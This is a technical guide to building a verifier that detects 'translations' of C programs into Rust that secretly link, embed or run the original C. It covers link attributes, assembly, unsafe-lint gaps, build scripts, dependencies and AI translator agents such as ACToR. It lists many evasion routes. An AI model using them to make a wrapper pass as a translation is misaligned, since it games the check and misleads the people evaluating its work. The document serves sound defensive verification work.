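When a function is missing at link time, the linker error includes its name. Rust (2025) gave an example when it updated the C library for its musl targets. The linker reported an "undefined reference" to `open64`, and rustc added a note that it couldn't find some `extern` functions and that native libraries might be missing. A wrapper whose C code is missing should fail in the same way, with `adler32` in place of `open64`. LLD uses the words "undefined symbol" instead, so a verifier should search for the function's name rather than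 the whole message. If the build command names a file that no longer exists, the error is about the file, not the function.

Each submission below gets its checksum from C code. According to the documented rules, the results should be as follows if the verifier applies one ban at a time. "Fixed linker and flags" means that the verifier uses the environment variables and named target from the command above, but still uses the submitted configuration files.

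| How the C gets in | No submitted configuration files | Fixed linker and flags | No binary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration file passes `adler32.o` to the linker | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A configuration file passes `adler32.c` to the linker | Fails | Fails | Builds |
| A configuration file replaces the linker with a script that adds `adler32.c` | Fails | Fails | Builds |
| A link attribute names `libadler32.a`, and a submitted `-L` flag gives the folder | Fails | Fails | Fails |
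| A link attribute names `libadler32.a`, and `[env]` gives the folder | Fails | Builds | Fails |
| A build script passes `adler32.o` to the linker | Builds | Builds | Fails |
| A link attribute names the system's copy of zlib | Builds | Builds | Builds |

Ignoring submitted configuration files is the most useful of these restrictions because it stops the first five submissions and hardly inconveniences honest translators. The ban on binary files stops the sixth submission, which contains a precompiled object file, and a ban on build scripts would stop it too.

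The last submission gets past every ban in the table. Removing zlib's development files from the build machine would stop it as written, because the linker would no longer find a library called `z`. But a submission could still use an attribute with `+verbatim` to link the run-time file, `libz.so.1`, by its exact name, and the machine may have to keep that file because GNU ld needs zlib on many Linux systems. The verifier has to reject the foreign declaration in the Rust source to block this route reliably.

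## Foreign declarations, assembly and the ban on unsafe code

After the linker adds C code to a program, something still has to start it, usually Rust code that declares the C function and calls it. Both steps leave traces in the source, so the source is the best place to catch a submission that links the system's copy of zlib.

C can also run without the submission's Rust code calling it. The linker can connect the system's start-up code to a `main` function written in C, or include a C "constructor", a function that runs before `main`. It can also link the Rust standard library's calls to C library functions, such as `write`, to functions of the same name in the submission's own archive. None of these needs a foreign declaration, so the verifier has to stop the C from reaching the linker.

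### Foreign blocks in the 2021 and 2024 editions

Rust puts changes that would break old code into editions. Each package picks one in its manifest, with a line such as `edition = "2021"`, and gets the 2015 edition if the line is missing. Every edition before 2024 has the same rules for foreign declarations. Under those rules, a wrapper can look like this:

```rust
extern "C" {
    fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
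}

pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    unsafe { adler32(data.as_ptr(), data.len()) }
}
```

In editions before 2024, `unsafe` is required only at the call. The 2024 edition also requires it on the block that declares the C functions, which must begin with `unsafe extern "C" {`. RFC 3484, the design proposal for this change, argues that the block should be marked `unsafe`, like other promises the compiler can't check, because rustc can't check the declared types against the C code.

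Older editions accept `unsafe extern` too. In any edition, a block with this label can declare individual functions as safe:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    safe fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}

pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    adler32(data.as_ptr(), data.len())
}
```

The call now looks like any other Rust call. The proposal's examples are C's `sqrt`, which is safe because it accepts any number, and `strlen`, which is unsafe because it needs a valid pointer. By that standard `adler32` shouldn't be marked `safe`, since a wrong length makes it read past the end of the data, but rustc accepts the label. A verifier that looks for or counts unsafe blocks inside functions would find none in this wrapper.

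In older Rust editions, a crate that uses a plain `extern` block can avoid writing `unsafe`. Only calling a foreign function is unsafe, so the crate can declare `adler32` and pass the function to a dependency that calls it.

### Three forms of assembly

Assembly can bring compiled C into a program without a C file, a binary file or a library to link. The submitter can compile `adler32.c` to assembly text, for example with `gcc -S`, and put that text in the Rust source. LLVM then converts each line into the matching machine instruction without checking types or array bounds. The submission is still a wrapper because a C compiler generated the instructions that add up A and B, even though no C compiler runs during the build.

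Rust has three macros for assembly, which the Rust Project's *Inline assembly* describes:

- `asm!` puts instructions inside an ordinary function and needs an unsafe block. The documentation's example multiplies a number by 6, by adding twice the number to four times the number.
- `global_asm!` goes outside any function and can define whole functions. The macro itself needs no unsafe block, but Rust code needs a foreign declaration to call what it defines.
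- `naked_asm!` supplies the entire body of a "naked" function, one to which rustc adds no instructions of its own.

With `global_asm!`, the assembly can stay in its own file:

```rust
use std::arch::global_asm;

global_asm!(include_str!("adler32.s"), options(att_syntax));

unsafe extern "C" {
    fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}
```

The option tells rustc to expect the assembly syntax that GCC writes by default on x86 processors. The Rust Project's *RFC 1548* lists including a separate assembly file "without needing hacks in the build system" as one of the macro's two main purposes. A verifier that bans build scripts and binary files would still accept this submission, because `adler32.s` is plain text.

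A naked function does the same job as a `global_asm!` block and a foreign declaration, with less code. It needs the attribute `#[unsafe(naked)]`, and its body must be a single `naked_asm!` call. Rustc turns it into something close to that block and declaration.

According to the Rust Blog's *Stabilizing naked functions* (2025), the `naked` attribute is unsafe because the calling convention, the signature and the instructions must all match. Other code can call a naked function like an ordinary Rust function, without a foreign declaration or the `unsafe` keyword.

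Hand-written assembly didn't come from C, but it isn't a translation into Rust either. A verifier can reject all assembly unless the original program contained some, such as the start-up code for a microcontroller. It then doesn't need to tell hand-written assembly from a compiler's output, which would be difficult.

Assembly code is also specific to one type of processor. Instructions for x86-64 don't assemble for ARM, and rustc reports an error if a crate uses an assembly macro on a processor that the macro doesn't support. A verifier can therefore build the submission for a second processor, and a failure is a good reason to look for assembly. The verifier has to run a full build, because `cargo check` stops before rustc assembles anything. A successful build doesn't rule out assembly, because a crate can use assembly on x86-64 and Rust on other processors.

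### What the unsafe_code lint reports

A lint is a check whose result rustc can ignore, print as a warning or treat as an error. By default, rustc ignores `unsafe_code`, the lint for unsafe code. The lint searches the parsed source for particular constructs without analysing what the code does, so it reports even an empty unsafe block.

The table combines the edition rules with the lint's current source code, mainly the Rust Project's *rustc_lint/builtin.rs* and, for attributes, *rustc_attr_parsing/safety.rs*.

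| In the Rust source | Needs the word `unsafe` in 2021? | In 2024? | Does `unsafe_code` report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to an ordinary foreign function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a foreign function declared `safe` | No | No | No, only the block that declares it |
| Foreign block | No | Yes | Only with the word `unsafe` |
| Unsafe function, trait or trait implementation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
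| `asm!` | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the unsafe code around it |
| `global_asm!` | No | No | Yes |
| Naked function | Yes | Yes | Yes, since Rust 1.98 |
| `no_mangle`, `export_name`, `link_section` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `#![no_main]`, which lets other code supply `main` | No | No | No |
| Starting another program | No | No | No |

The lint covers `no_mangle` and `export_name` because they set the name the linker sees. If two libraries export the same name, Rust can't guarantee which function the program will call. The third attribute, `link_section`, sets which part of the program file a function or piece of data goes in. It can put a list of numbers where the processor will execute it as machine code.

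The main gap in the ban on unsafe code is plain foreign blocks, which lack the word `unsafe`. The Rust Project deliberately left them out because reporting them would have caused many new errors in existing code. The Rust Project's *Static MISSING_UNSAFE_ON_EXTERN* describes a second lint that does report them. A verifier can turn on both lints or require the 2024 edition, in which a plain block is an error.

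Naked functions were a more serious gap until recently. Stable Rust has had them since version 1.88, but the lint covered only the three attributes in the table's export row. *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (JonathanBrouwer, 2026) extended it to every unsafe attribute from version 1.98. In versions 1.88 to 1.97, a crate could therefore forbid unsafe code and still contain all of `adler32` as assembly in a naked function. A verifier on one of those versions should search for `naked` separately.

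The lint's coverage may change again. In January 2026, Rust's language team discussed whether it should report code that only declares something unsafe to use, such as an unsafe function, but didn't reach a decision. Test files, one for each row of the table, would show any change when the verifier moves to a new compiler.

### Forbid, deny and where to set them

The levels `deny` and `forbid` both turn the `unsafe_code` lint into an error, but under `deny` any part of the crate can switch it off again with `#[allow(unsafe_code)]`. Under `forbid`, that attribute is itself an error, as the Rust Project's *reasons-forbidden.rs*, one of rustc's own tests, shows. A verifier therefore needs `forbid`, while `deny` suits developers who want occasional exceptions.

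The test also gives a reason for the ban, which rustc prints with each error: "our errors & omissions insurance policy doesn't cover unsafe Rust". A more serious reason could be useful with AI translators, because agents often lose track of the rules in their prompt during long tasks. The error message would repeat the rule whenever an agent broke it.

A developer can set the lint in the source by putting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate. The attribute covers all the modules in that crate, including Rust files that a build script generated. It doesn't cover other crates in the same package, so in `checksum` the line would have to appear in both the library and the program.

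The manifest can cover the whole package:

```toml
[lints.rust]
unsafe_code = "forbid"
```

A project with several packages can put the setting in a shared table, `[workspace.lints.rust]`. The shared setting applies only to packages that include `workspace = true` under their own `[lints]` heading.

The submitter controls both of these files, so the verifier should set the lint on the command line. It can add `-Funsafe-code` to the `RUSTFLAGS` variable, which applies the ban to every crate in the submission. If only one crate has to be free of unsafe code, this command is more precise:

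```sh
cargo rustc -p checksum --lib -- -Funsafe-code
```

Cargo applies the arguments after the bare `--` only to the crate that the command names. The Rust Project's *print=crate-root-lint-levels* describes a nightly option that prints the level of every lint at the top of a crate, which the verifier can use to confirm that the ban is in force.

### Why the ban doesn't reach dependencies

Rustc compiles one crate at a time and applies lints only to that crate. If a dependency wraps unsafe code in a safe function, the submission can call that function without triggering the lint.

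Adding the lint to `RUSTFLAGS` doesn't ban unsafe code in downloaded packages. Cargo passes those flags to dependencies too, but when it compiles a downloaded package, it also passes `--cap-lints allow`, which silences every lint. Cargo does this to keep their warnings out of the build and to stop new rustc lints from breaking packages that treat warnings as errors. It doesn't cap lints for packages that the submission includes by local path, so the ban works for them.

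The cap lowers even `forbid`, according to the Rust Project's guide to lint levels. A downloaded package can therefore contain unsafe code and still compile as a dependency, even with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of its source. Its author would see the error when building the package directly, but the error wouldn't appear in the submission's build. The Rust Project's *RFC 1193*, which introduced the cap, listed this kind of problem as a drawback, since some crates may rely on lints for memory safety.

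A wrapper program that starts rustc can raise the cap. In an issue on the Rust Project's tracker, a user described a wrapper that added `--cap-lints=forbid` ahead of Cargo's own arguments. Together with `-Funsafe-code`, this banned unsafe code in all dependencies. The user had no way to exempt individual packages, which most projects would need to do because many reputable Rust packages contain some unsafe code. To allow exemptions, a verifier could write a wrapper that checks each crate's name against a list.

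### Macros from other crates

A macro from a dependency can place unsafe code in the crate that uses it. If the macro expands to an unsafe block containing a call to `adler32`, that block is then in the submission's own crate, where unsafe code is forbidden.

Rustc probably doesn't report unsafe code that comes from another crate's macro. In a Rust Project discussion (2018), a maintainer explained that rustc intentionally skips lints on such code because the current crate's developer can't do much about it. A lint can opt out of this rule, and *Enable report_in_external_macro in unaligned_references* (taiki-e, 2021) made that change for a lint about misaligned data. But an older copy of rustc's source from the Rust Project declares the `unsafe_code` lint without the opt-out.

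The blog post *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* describes a contrary case. Its project forbids unsafe code in every production crate but had to relax the rule in a couple of files, where the only unsafe code was generated by a macro from the package `linkme`. At least two explanations are possible. A procedural macro can label its output as if the user had written it, and the lint would then apply. Or the macro might try to switch the lint off, which also causes an error. The Rust Project's *forbid-macro-with-deny.rs* tests that rustc rejects a macro containing `allow(unsafe_code)` in a crate that forbids unsafe code.

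A verifier shouldn't rely on either behaviour. It can test its own version of rustc by defining a macro with an unsafe block in one crate and using it in another. If rustc accepts the code, the verifier has to inspect the expanded source or restrict which packages may supply macros. Macros that the submission defines and uses in the same crate aren't a problem, because the lint reports unsafe code in their output as usual.

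The standard library has a separate exemption for its macros that use unsafe code internally. The attribute `allow_internal_unsafe` keeps the lint from reporting that code when other crates use the macros. Other packages can use this attribute only on nightly Rust, and a crate that forbids unsafe code can't define a macro with it, according to the Rust Project's *lint forbid internal unsafe.stderr*.

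### Is forbidding unsafe code enough?

If Rust can't call C without unsafe code, then banning unsafe code might seem to make all the other restrictions unnecessary. The Rust Project's *Unsafety*, part of the official language reference, appears to support this, since it lists calling a foreign function and declaring a foreign block among the operations that safe Rust doesn't allow. The ban would also be easy to enforce, and it would exclude C2Rust's output as well as wrappers. It is a reasonable requirement for a translator, since Reboot translated six interpreters without unsafe blocks.

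The argument is nearly right for some submissions. If a single crate uses the 2024 edition, has no dependencies and compiles under `forbid` with a recent rustc, its Rust code can't call a C function in the same program, even if the linker has added one. The zlib wrapper fails because of its foreign block, and the assembly versions fail too.

But the argument is about calls from Rust, and C can run without one. Under the 2021 edition, this is a complete program:

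```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
#![no_main]

#[link(name = "original", kind = "static")]
extern "C" {}
```

If `liboriginal.a` contains the original C program, including its `main`, the build produces that C program. The lint does not fire because the foreign block is empty and not marked `unsafe`. The 2024 edition would reject the block, but a build script or a linker argument could supply the same archive. The ban on unsafe code therefore has to be combined with control over the linker's inputs. The ban also does not prevent a submission from running the original program as a separate process.

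Dependencies are a larger loophole in practice, because programmers routinely use C libraries through safe Rust packages. Only a restriction on which packages are allowed can exclude a submission that does this.

A library that C programs have to load needs export attributes, which trigger the lint even if every function is written in Rust. The ban can therefore cover the core crate but not the thin crate that exports it.

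Finally, because of rustc's known safety bugs, even a crate that passes the lint could in principle do things that safe Rust shouldn't allow.

### Searching for the word "unsafe"

A text search for `unsafe` is quicker to set up than a lint against unsafe code and works without compiling anything. It finds the word in macro definitions, in the source of dependencies and in code that the current build leaves out. The lint covers only the configuration that the verifier builds, because rustc removes code for other processors or disabled features before the lint runs.

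The search also finds naked functions on compiler versions where the lint missed them. folkertdev (2025), in *enforce unsafe attributes in pre-2024 editions by default*, made all attributes of this kind except the three older ones require the word `unsafe` in every edition.

But the search misses `global_asm!` in every edition, and in older editions it also misses plain foreign blocks and the three export and section attributes. It also produces false alarms, because the word `unsafe` appears in comments, in text that the program prints and in the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which bans unsafe code.

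For a program or a core crate, the lint is the better main check, and a search is an easy addition. An exporting crate can't pass the lint, so the verifier has to search for something more specific than the word `extern`, which both imports and exports use. In an export, `extern "C"` comes before a `fn` with a body, while in an import, `extern` comes before an opening brace, and the `"C"` may be missing or name a different calling convention. A program that parses the Rust source can tell the two apart reliably, and can also reject assembly macros, link attributes and `no_main`. It should run on the source after macro expansion.

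## Build-wide restrictions and the routes each one closes

A lint or a source search covers only the submission's own code. The submitter usually also writes the manifest, which sets the code's edition, its dependencies and whether a build script runs first. A verifier can also restrict the whole build by writing the build files itself, limiting the packages Cargo may use and keeping C off the machine.

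### Files that the verifier writes

A Cargo package needs very little apart from source code. The verifier can write the other files once per task and copy the submitter's Rust files in beside them. For the `checksum` package, this manifest would do:

```toml
[package]
name = "checksum"
version = "0.1.0"
edition = "2024"
build = false
autobins = false

[lib]
path = "src/lib.rs"

[[bin]]
name = "checksum"
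path = "src/main.rs"

[lints.rust]
unsafe_code = "forbid"

[dependencies]
```

The `autobins` line stops Cargo from building extra programs it finds in `src/bin`. The empty table at the end is for any packages the verifier allows. This manifest also prevents the submission from defining a procedural macro, which would need a separate crate with its own manifest.

The verifier should also supply the lock file, Cargo's configuration and the compiler version. Copying the accepted files into an empty folder is safer than deleting dangerous files from the submission, because a list of dangerous files can easily miss one, such as the old `.cargo/config`. The copying program should skip symbolic links, which can point to files elsewhere on the machine.

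A verifier that accepts only Rust source has to check more than file names, because the macro `include_str!` can read any text file, including an assembly listing named `table.rs`. Running every file through a Rust parser catches this. It also rejects a few legitimate files in which programmers keep a long table as a fragment of Rust that doesn't parse alone. They can paste the table into a normal source file instead.

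### How ACToR protects its files

ACToR, the system in which one agent translates and another searches for differences, has a rule of this kind. The translating agent may change only the translated Rust source file, and the testing agent may change only the test cases. Li and colleagues enforce this indirectly by having ACToR undo an agent's changes to any other file after each iteration. This works with any agent software and doesn't rely on the agent following a rule in its prompt.

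An edit to a build file takes effect until ACToR undoes it, so it could affect the results when the agent compiles and tests its own work during the iteration. Restoring a file also requires a good earlier version, and it isn't clear that one exists for the manifest. The prompt tells the translating agent to initialize a new Cargo project, so the agent presumably writes the first `Cargo.toml` itself. Li and colleagues don't say whether the agent may edit that file later. If it may not, ACToR would preserve whatever the agent wrote at the start, including any linker setting or unwanted dependency.

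They do describe the build scripts as read-only, but these may be the C project's makefiles, since the testing agent is prompted to compile the C with `make`. The automatic check at the end of each translation step covers only whether the Rust compiles, whether it contains unsafe code and whether it passes the tests, so it would not expose a dependency that bundles C.

This is no reason to doubt the published translations, which Li and colleagues also reviewed by hand. But anyone copying the design should put the manifest in place before the agent starts and repeat the final build in a fresh folder.

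### Fixing the packages

An allowlist specifies the packages and exact versions that a submission may use. The lock file records those versions, along with a checksum for each package that comes from a registry such as crates.io, Rust's public registry.

Cargo's `--locked` option makes a build fail if the lock file, `Cargo.lock`, is missing or would have to change. `--offline` keeps Cargo off the network, and `--frozen` combines the two. These options restrict only Cargo, so a dependency's build script could still download something unless a sandbox blocks it.

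`cargo vendor` copies the source of every package into a local folder. The verifier has to make this copy itself, because someone who changes a file can also change the list of checksums that comes with each package. The folder is also a convenient place to look for C, because it contains everything that Cargo would otherwise download.

Cargo 1.100 added a related setting. According to Releasebot, it lets a project skip package versions published within the last few days, so that people have time to discover malicious releases. The setting would also hinder a submitter who published a C-bundling package just before submitting. But Cargo exempts versions already in the lock file, so the setting achieves little if the submitter supplies that file.

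### Why one permitted package can be enough

A Rust package can contain C source, precompiled archives and a build script as well as Rust code. Permitting the package permits all of these, along with everything the package depends on. Rust's guide to build scripts gives the example of `git2`, a safe interface to the C library libgit2. The C comes in through `libgit2-sys`, which `git2` depends on, so a list of the submission's direct dependencies would show only `git2`.

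Optional features complicate this further. According to Lib.rs' *cargo-geiger*, this tool for counting unsafe code normally looks for the system's copy of OpenSSL, a C library for encryption, but with the feature `vendored-openssl` it builds its own copy and links it into the program. If one package turns on a feature of a shared dependency, the other packages in the build usually get that feature too. A reviewer therefore has to examine each package with the features that the build will use.

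An allowlist written for security can still let in a lot of C. A Rust guide on amcrypto.jp gives an example configuration that allows build scripts in only two packages, `ring` and `aws-lc-sys`. Both are respectable cryptography packages that compile C.

### Checking packages with cargo-deny

cargo-deny is a tool from Embark Studios that checks a project's packages against a set of rules. This configuration would suit a translation that may use one outside package, `memchr`, which searches for bytes:

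```toml
[bans]
allow = ["checksum", "memchr"]

[bans.build]
allow-build-scripts = []
executables = "deny"
include-archives = true
include-workspace = true
script-extensions = ["c", "s"]
```

According to Embark Studios' *The [bans] section*, cargo-deny rejects every package that isn't in the `allow` list, even if it's an indirect dependency. An empty `allow-build-scripts` list bans all build scripts, but omitting the setting permits them all.

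Two of the other lines reverse cargo-deny's defaults. It normally ignores object files and static archives, because they can't run until something links them, and it trusts the project's own packages. In a translation, linking those files is the problem, and the project's own packages are the ones under suspicion. The setting in the last line is meant to find scripts in languages such as Python, but it accepts any file extension, so it can also look for C and assembly files.

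These file checks apply only to packages that run code at compile time, meaning those with a build script or a procedural macro. cargo-deny wouldn't check the files in any other package, even if it contained `libadler32.a`.

Exceptions can also be too broad. If a rule exempts a package whose build script has a particular checksum, cargo-deny skips the rest of its scan of that package. According to a bug report still open in 2025, in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EmbarkStudios/cargo-deny issues and pull requests*, allowing a package's build script also allows executables in the package. Embark Studios warns that the checks don't protect against malicious code even without such exceptions. They miss compressed executables, for example, and a build script can include code from a second file, which can change without changing the script's checksum.

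cargo-deny is therefore good at enforcing a list that somebody has already reviewed, but it can't do the review. A verifier that reads the saved output of permitted build scripts should also know that Cargo 1.100 moved those files. Releasebot's copy of the release notes advises tools to use Cargo's JSON messages to find them.

### What cargo-vet, cargo-geiger and Cackle check

Three other tools help people judge their dependencies, but none was designed to find C. A package can do well in all three and still contain C code.

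cargo-vet keeps records of human reviews. Mozilla started it, Google uses it too, and a project can import reviews from organisations that it trusts, according to Rust Secure Code. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two standards. A package is `safe-to-run` if someone can build and test it without surprises, such as a program that reads private files. It is `safe-to-deploy` if it won't introduce a serious security vulnerability, and for this the reviewer has to understand all its unsafe code. By default, cargo-vet requires the second standard for ordinary and build dependencies, including indirect ones, as Mozilla's *Specifying Policies* explains.

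Neither standard prohibits C code, so a carefully written binding to zlib could meet both. However, cargo-vet lets projects define their own criteria, so a verifier could add one called `no-native-code` and record its own reviews against it. Imported reviews wouldn't help much, because those reviewers weren't checking for native code.

cargo-geiger counts unsafe Rust in a package and its dependencies. It gives two figures, one for the unsafe code that the build uses and one for all the unsafe code in the package. It doesn't count C, so a wrapper can score better than an honest package. The tool also misses unsafe code inside macros, and probably code that a build script generates. Lib.rs describes its results as statistics for auditors, not a verdict on whether code is secure.

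cargo-geiger prints a package in green if it finds no unsafe code there and every entry file that the build uses forbids unsafe code. Such a package is unlikely to call C directly, although it may have a build script or depend on a package that does call C. Green packages are a good starting point for an allowlist.

Cackle, also called cargo-acl, examines compiled code, as Lattimore (2023) describes in *Making Rust supply chain attacks harder with Cackle*. The user sorts functions into groups, such as network, file and process functions, and says which packages may use each group. Cackle then runs an ordinary build, but starts rustc, the linker and the build scripts through its own programs. It reads the object files to see which functions refer to which others, and uses debugging information to trace each reference to a source file and a package. It ignores functions that the finished program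 can't reach. According to Cackle's FAQ, the user has to approve the restricted functions that a build script uses before Cackle lets the script run.

Two of these checks are relevant to wrappers. Cackle reports any build script that specifies extra linker arguments, because those arguments can bring in code that Cackle hasn't checked. It also reports the use of `std::process::Command`, the standard way to start another program. Neither the unsafe-code lint nor any of Cargo's settings would catch that use.

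But Cackle recognises restricted functions by their Rust names, and C code can start a process without using them. Lattimore also writes that a package allowed to use unsafe code could in theory do just about anything. Cackle runs only on Linux, and its *cargo-acl 0.9.0* tells users to assume that people can get around it.

### A build machine without the C program

A finished translation doesn't need the C source, so the verifier can build submissions on a machine that has never held the C source or a compiled copy of the original program. Otherwise, even a submission containing only Rust files could copy the compiled original into itself with `include_bytes!`, which accepts a path outside the package.

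The tests still need the original C program's output. The verifier can run that program on another machine beforehand and save its output for each test input. If a testing agent invents new inputs as it goes, as in ACToR, it can send them to that machine and get the output back.

Removing the C compiler is harder because, on Linux, rustc normally links through `cc`. For an ordinary program that uses the GNU C library, linking requires:

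- a linker, such as Rust's copy of LLD
- a few small object files, such as `crt1.o`, that contain the start-up code
- the C library, and a support library that Rust uses to clean up after a panic
- the flags that tell the linker where to find these files

The `cc` command supplies the flags. None of this involves compiling C, so the verifier can keep the linking half of GCC and remove the other half. When `gcc` receives a C file, it starts a separate program called `cc1`, which does the compiling. This command deletes it:

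```sh
rm "$(gcc -print-prog-name=cc1)"
```

After that, `gcc` can still link Rust programs but reports an error when given `adler32.c`. The verifier can also delete GCC's assembler, because rustc uses LLVM to assemble the assembly code in Rust source. This approach doesn't work with clang, where one program is both driver and compiler.

The verifier can also build for the musl variant of Linux. Rust's installer supplies the start-up files and a static C library for that target, so the verifier can set the linker to `rust-lld` and do without `cc`. LLD has no built-in list of system folders to search, so a link attribute that names the system's zlib should fail as well. However, build scripts and procedural macros run on the build machine and are usually linked with its `cc`, so this option mainly suits submissions that use neither. musl also differs from the GNU C library in some details,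 such as how fast it allocates memory, which could matter if the verifier measures speed.

A build script can bring its own small C compiler to a build machine that has none. The test machine shouldn't have a C compiler either, because a Rust program could store C source as text and compile it at startup.

### Which restriction closes which route

The table below applies one restriction at a time and leaves everything else to the submitter. The results follow from the documented rules. These are the six restrictions:

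- No build script: the submission's own packages have `build = false`, but dependencies may have scripts.
- Forbid unsafe code: rustc 1.98 or later compiles the submission's crates with `-Funsafe-code` and `-Fmissing-unsafe-on-extern`, which also bans plain foreign blocks.
- Fixed manifest and configuration: the verifier writes these files. It includes the ordinary dependencies that the submitter asks for, but no build dependencies, and it doesn't set `build`.
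- Dependency allowlist: Cargo may use only exact package versions that someone has reviewed for C, build scripts and macros.
- No C compiler: the build machine has GCC without `cc1`.
- Source files only: apart from manifests and configuration files, everything in the submission has to parse as Rust.

"Closed" means that the route no longer brings C into the tested program. "Partly" means that some versions of it still do.

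| Route | No build script | Forbid unsafe code | Fixed manifest and configuration | Dependency allowlist | No C compiler | Source files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build script with the `cc` crate | Closed: the script doesn't run | Partly: C can still supply `main` | Closed: the script can't use the crate | Closed: the crate isn't on the list | Partly: the script can bring a compiler | Partly: the script can hold the C as text |
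| Build script that calls a compiler | Closed: the script doesn't run | Partly: C can still supply `main` | Open: Cargo finds `build.rs` by itself | Open: the standard library is enough | Partly: the script can bring a compiler | Partly: the script can hold the C as text |
| Procedural macro | Open: macros don't need a script | Partly: rustc may skip a macro's output | Partly: dependencies can supply macros | Partly: the submission can define its own | Open: a macro can return assembly | Open: a macro is Rust source |
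| Link attribute | Open: it is in the source | Closed: rustc rejects the foreign block | Partly: system libraries still link | Open: it needs no package | Open: the library is already compiled | Partly: system libraries still link |
| Linker argument | Partly: a configuration file can pass it | Partly: C can still supply `main` | Partly: a build script can pass it | Open: it needs no package | Partly: object files still link | Partly: it can name a file on the machine |
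| Configuration file | Open: Cargo still reads it | Open: it can replace rustc | Closed: Cargo reads only the verifier's | Open: it needs no package | Partly: it can link an object file | Partly: it can name a file on the machine |
| Precompiled object file | Partly: a configuration file can link it | Partly: C can still supply `main` | Partly: a build script can link it | Open: it needs no package | Open: it is already compiled | Partly: a script can write it from numbers |
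| Assembly | Open: it is in the source | Closed: rustc reports it | Open: it is in the source | Open: it needs no package | Open: LLVM assembles it | Open: it fits in a Rust file |
| Dependency that bundles C | Open: its own script still runs | Open: the lint doesn't cover it | Open: the manifest still lists it | Closed: the reviewer rejects it | Partly: precompiled libraries still link | Open: Cargo fetches it separately |
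| Program started at run time | Open: it starts after the build | Open: it needs no unsafe code | Open: it needs no setting | Open: the standard library is enough | Open: it is already compiled | Partly: the submission can hold it as numbers |

The least certain result is whether the ban on unsafe code blocks unsafe code from macros. japaric (2018), in *#[deny] in expansion of proc macro is ignored*, was pleased that rustc skips lints in code from another crate's macro, because japaric's macros no longer had to turn off the unsafe-code lint for their users. But the `linkme` macro triggered the lint in *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word*. Until the verifier has tested its own compiler, it should assume that a macro can get unsafe code past the ban.

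### The smallest combination that closes the build

Four of the restrictions are indispensable, because each is the only one that fully closes some route:

- Only `build = false` stops a build script that calls a compiler directly.
- Only the ban on unsafe code stops assembly and link attributes in the submission's source.
- Only a fixed manifest and configuration stops a submitted configuration file.
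- Only the allowlist stops a dependency that bundles C.

These four restrictions also cover the remaining build-time routes. A procedural macro has to come from the submission, which the fixed manifest rules out, or from a dependency, which a reviewer has checked. A precompiled object file has to reach the linker through a build script, a configuration file, a link attribute or a dependency, and the restrictions together cover all of these. Only a build script or a configuration file can pass a linker argument, so that route is covered too.

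The manifest at the start of this section already turns off build scripts, bans unsafe code and lists the dependencies. It uses the 2024 edition, which makes plain foreign blocks an error, so the second lint isn't needed. The verifier still has to keep the submission's configuration files out, add `--frozen` to the build command and review the packages on its list.

The review should answer three questions about each package:

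- Does it contain or link any C, with the features that the build uses?
- What does its build script do, if it has one?
- Does it offer macros that produce unsafe code, foreign declarations or assembly?

A harmless package could provide a macro that wraps the caller's own code in an unsafe block. If rustc skips the lint against unsafe code in that block, a submission could use the macro to call C.

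The other two restrictions don't close more routes, but they help if the reviewer makes a mistake. For example, if a permitted package compiles a C file, the build fails on a machine without `cc1`, and leaving `cc1` out takes almost no effort.

When C programs have to load a Rust library, the ban on unsafe code can cover only the library's core crate, so the crate that exports its functions to C needs the source check for foreign blocks, assembly and link attributes instead.

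Before relying on these restrictions, the verifier should write nine small Adler-32 packages, one for each build-time route, and check that the build rejects them all. The verifier should also check that the build accepts several legitimate packages, because a broken build machine would reject all nine too.

The four restrictions together don't block the route in the last row of the table, where a Rust program starts the original C program and copies its output. To block it, the original has to be kept where the tested program can't reach it. Cackle's process check or a search for `std::process` would find the usual way of starting another program, but a translated shell, or a program like `xargs` that exists to start other programs, needs an exception to these checks.

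### The cost to honest translations

The ban on build scripts and the fixed manifest and configuration are a small burden for honest translators. They can't arrange the project as they like, and they have to ask for dependencies instead of adding them. It helps to give an AI translator the verifier's own manifest and build command from the start, because otherwise it may work for hours on a design that uses a forbidden package and only find out at the end that the package isn't allowed.

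A program that includes text or images at compile time can pass the four restrictions but would fail the source-files-only rule. This is a reason to omit that rule or add exceptions for particular data files.

Banning unsafe code limits some programs more than others, because Rust's standard library doesn't cover everything a C program can do through the operating system. For example, `ls -l` shows the name of each file's owner, but the file system stores only a number. Rust's standard library has no equivalent of the C function that looks up the name, so a safe translation has to either read the user list itself, which misses users defined elsewhere on the network, or use a package that calls the C function. That package would contain unsafe code and a foreign declaration, so the reviewer has to decide whether the call is an acceptable use of the C library.

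The allowlist takes the most work. When Lattimore ran Cackle on a few popular Rust programs, slightly under half of the packages needed no special permissions. The most common permission by far was for unsafe code, and Lattimore couldn't see why some of those packages needed it. A reviewer would therefore have to look closely at more than half the packages in a typical program. The guide on amcrypto.jp recommends starting an audit with an empty list of permitted build scripts, but calls an empty list unrealistic for most working projects.

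The verifier can review a common set of packages once, use it for every task, and let translators request additions. The verifier has to review a package again only when its version or features change.

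## Inspecting the finished program and running it without native code

A verifier can also look for C in a build's output. This helps when a restriction fails, for example because a reviewer approved a package that compiles a C file. The examples below compare two versions of the `checksum` package, a genuine Rust implementation and a wrapper whose build script compiles `adler32.c` with the `cc` crate. They assume the restrictions are off, so both versions build.

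### Cargo's build messages

With the option `--message-format=json`, Cargo prints structured data about each step of a build. For the wrapper, the output includes a message like this one, with shortened paths:

```json
{
  "reason": "build-script-executed",
  "package_id": "path+file:///work/checksum#0.1.0",
  "linked_libs": ["static=adler32"],
  "linked_paths": ["native=/work/target/out"],
  "cfgs": [],
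  "env": [],
  "out_dir": "/work/target/out"
}
```

The honest package has no build script, so Cargo prints no such message for it. According to Rust's *External tools*, Cargo prints the message even if it reuses the script's earlier result instead of rerunning it.

If the verifier bans build scripts, it should reject any submission that produces this message, even if the lists in it are empty, because those lists leave out linker arguments.

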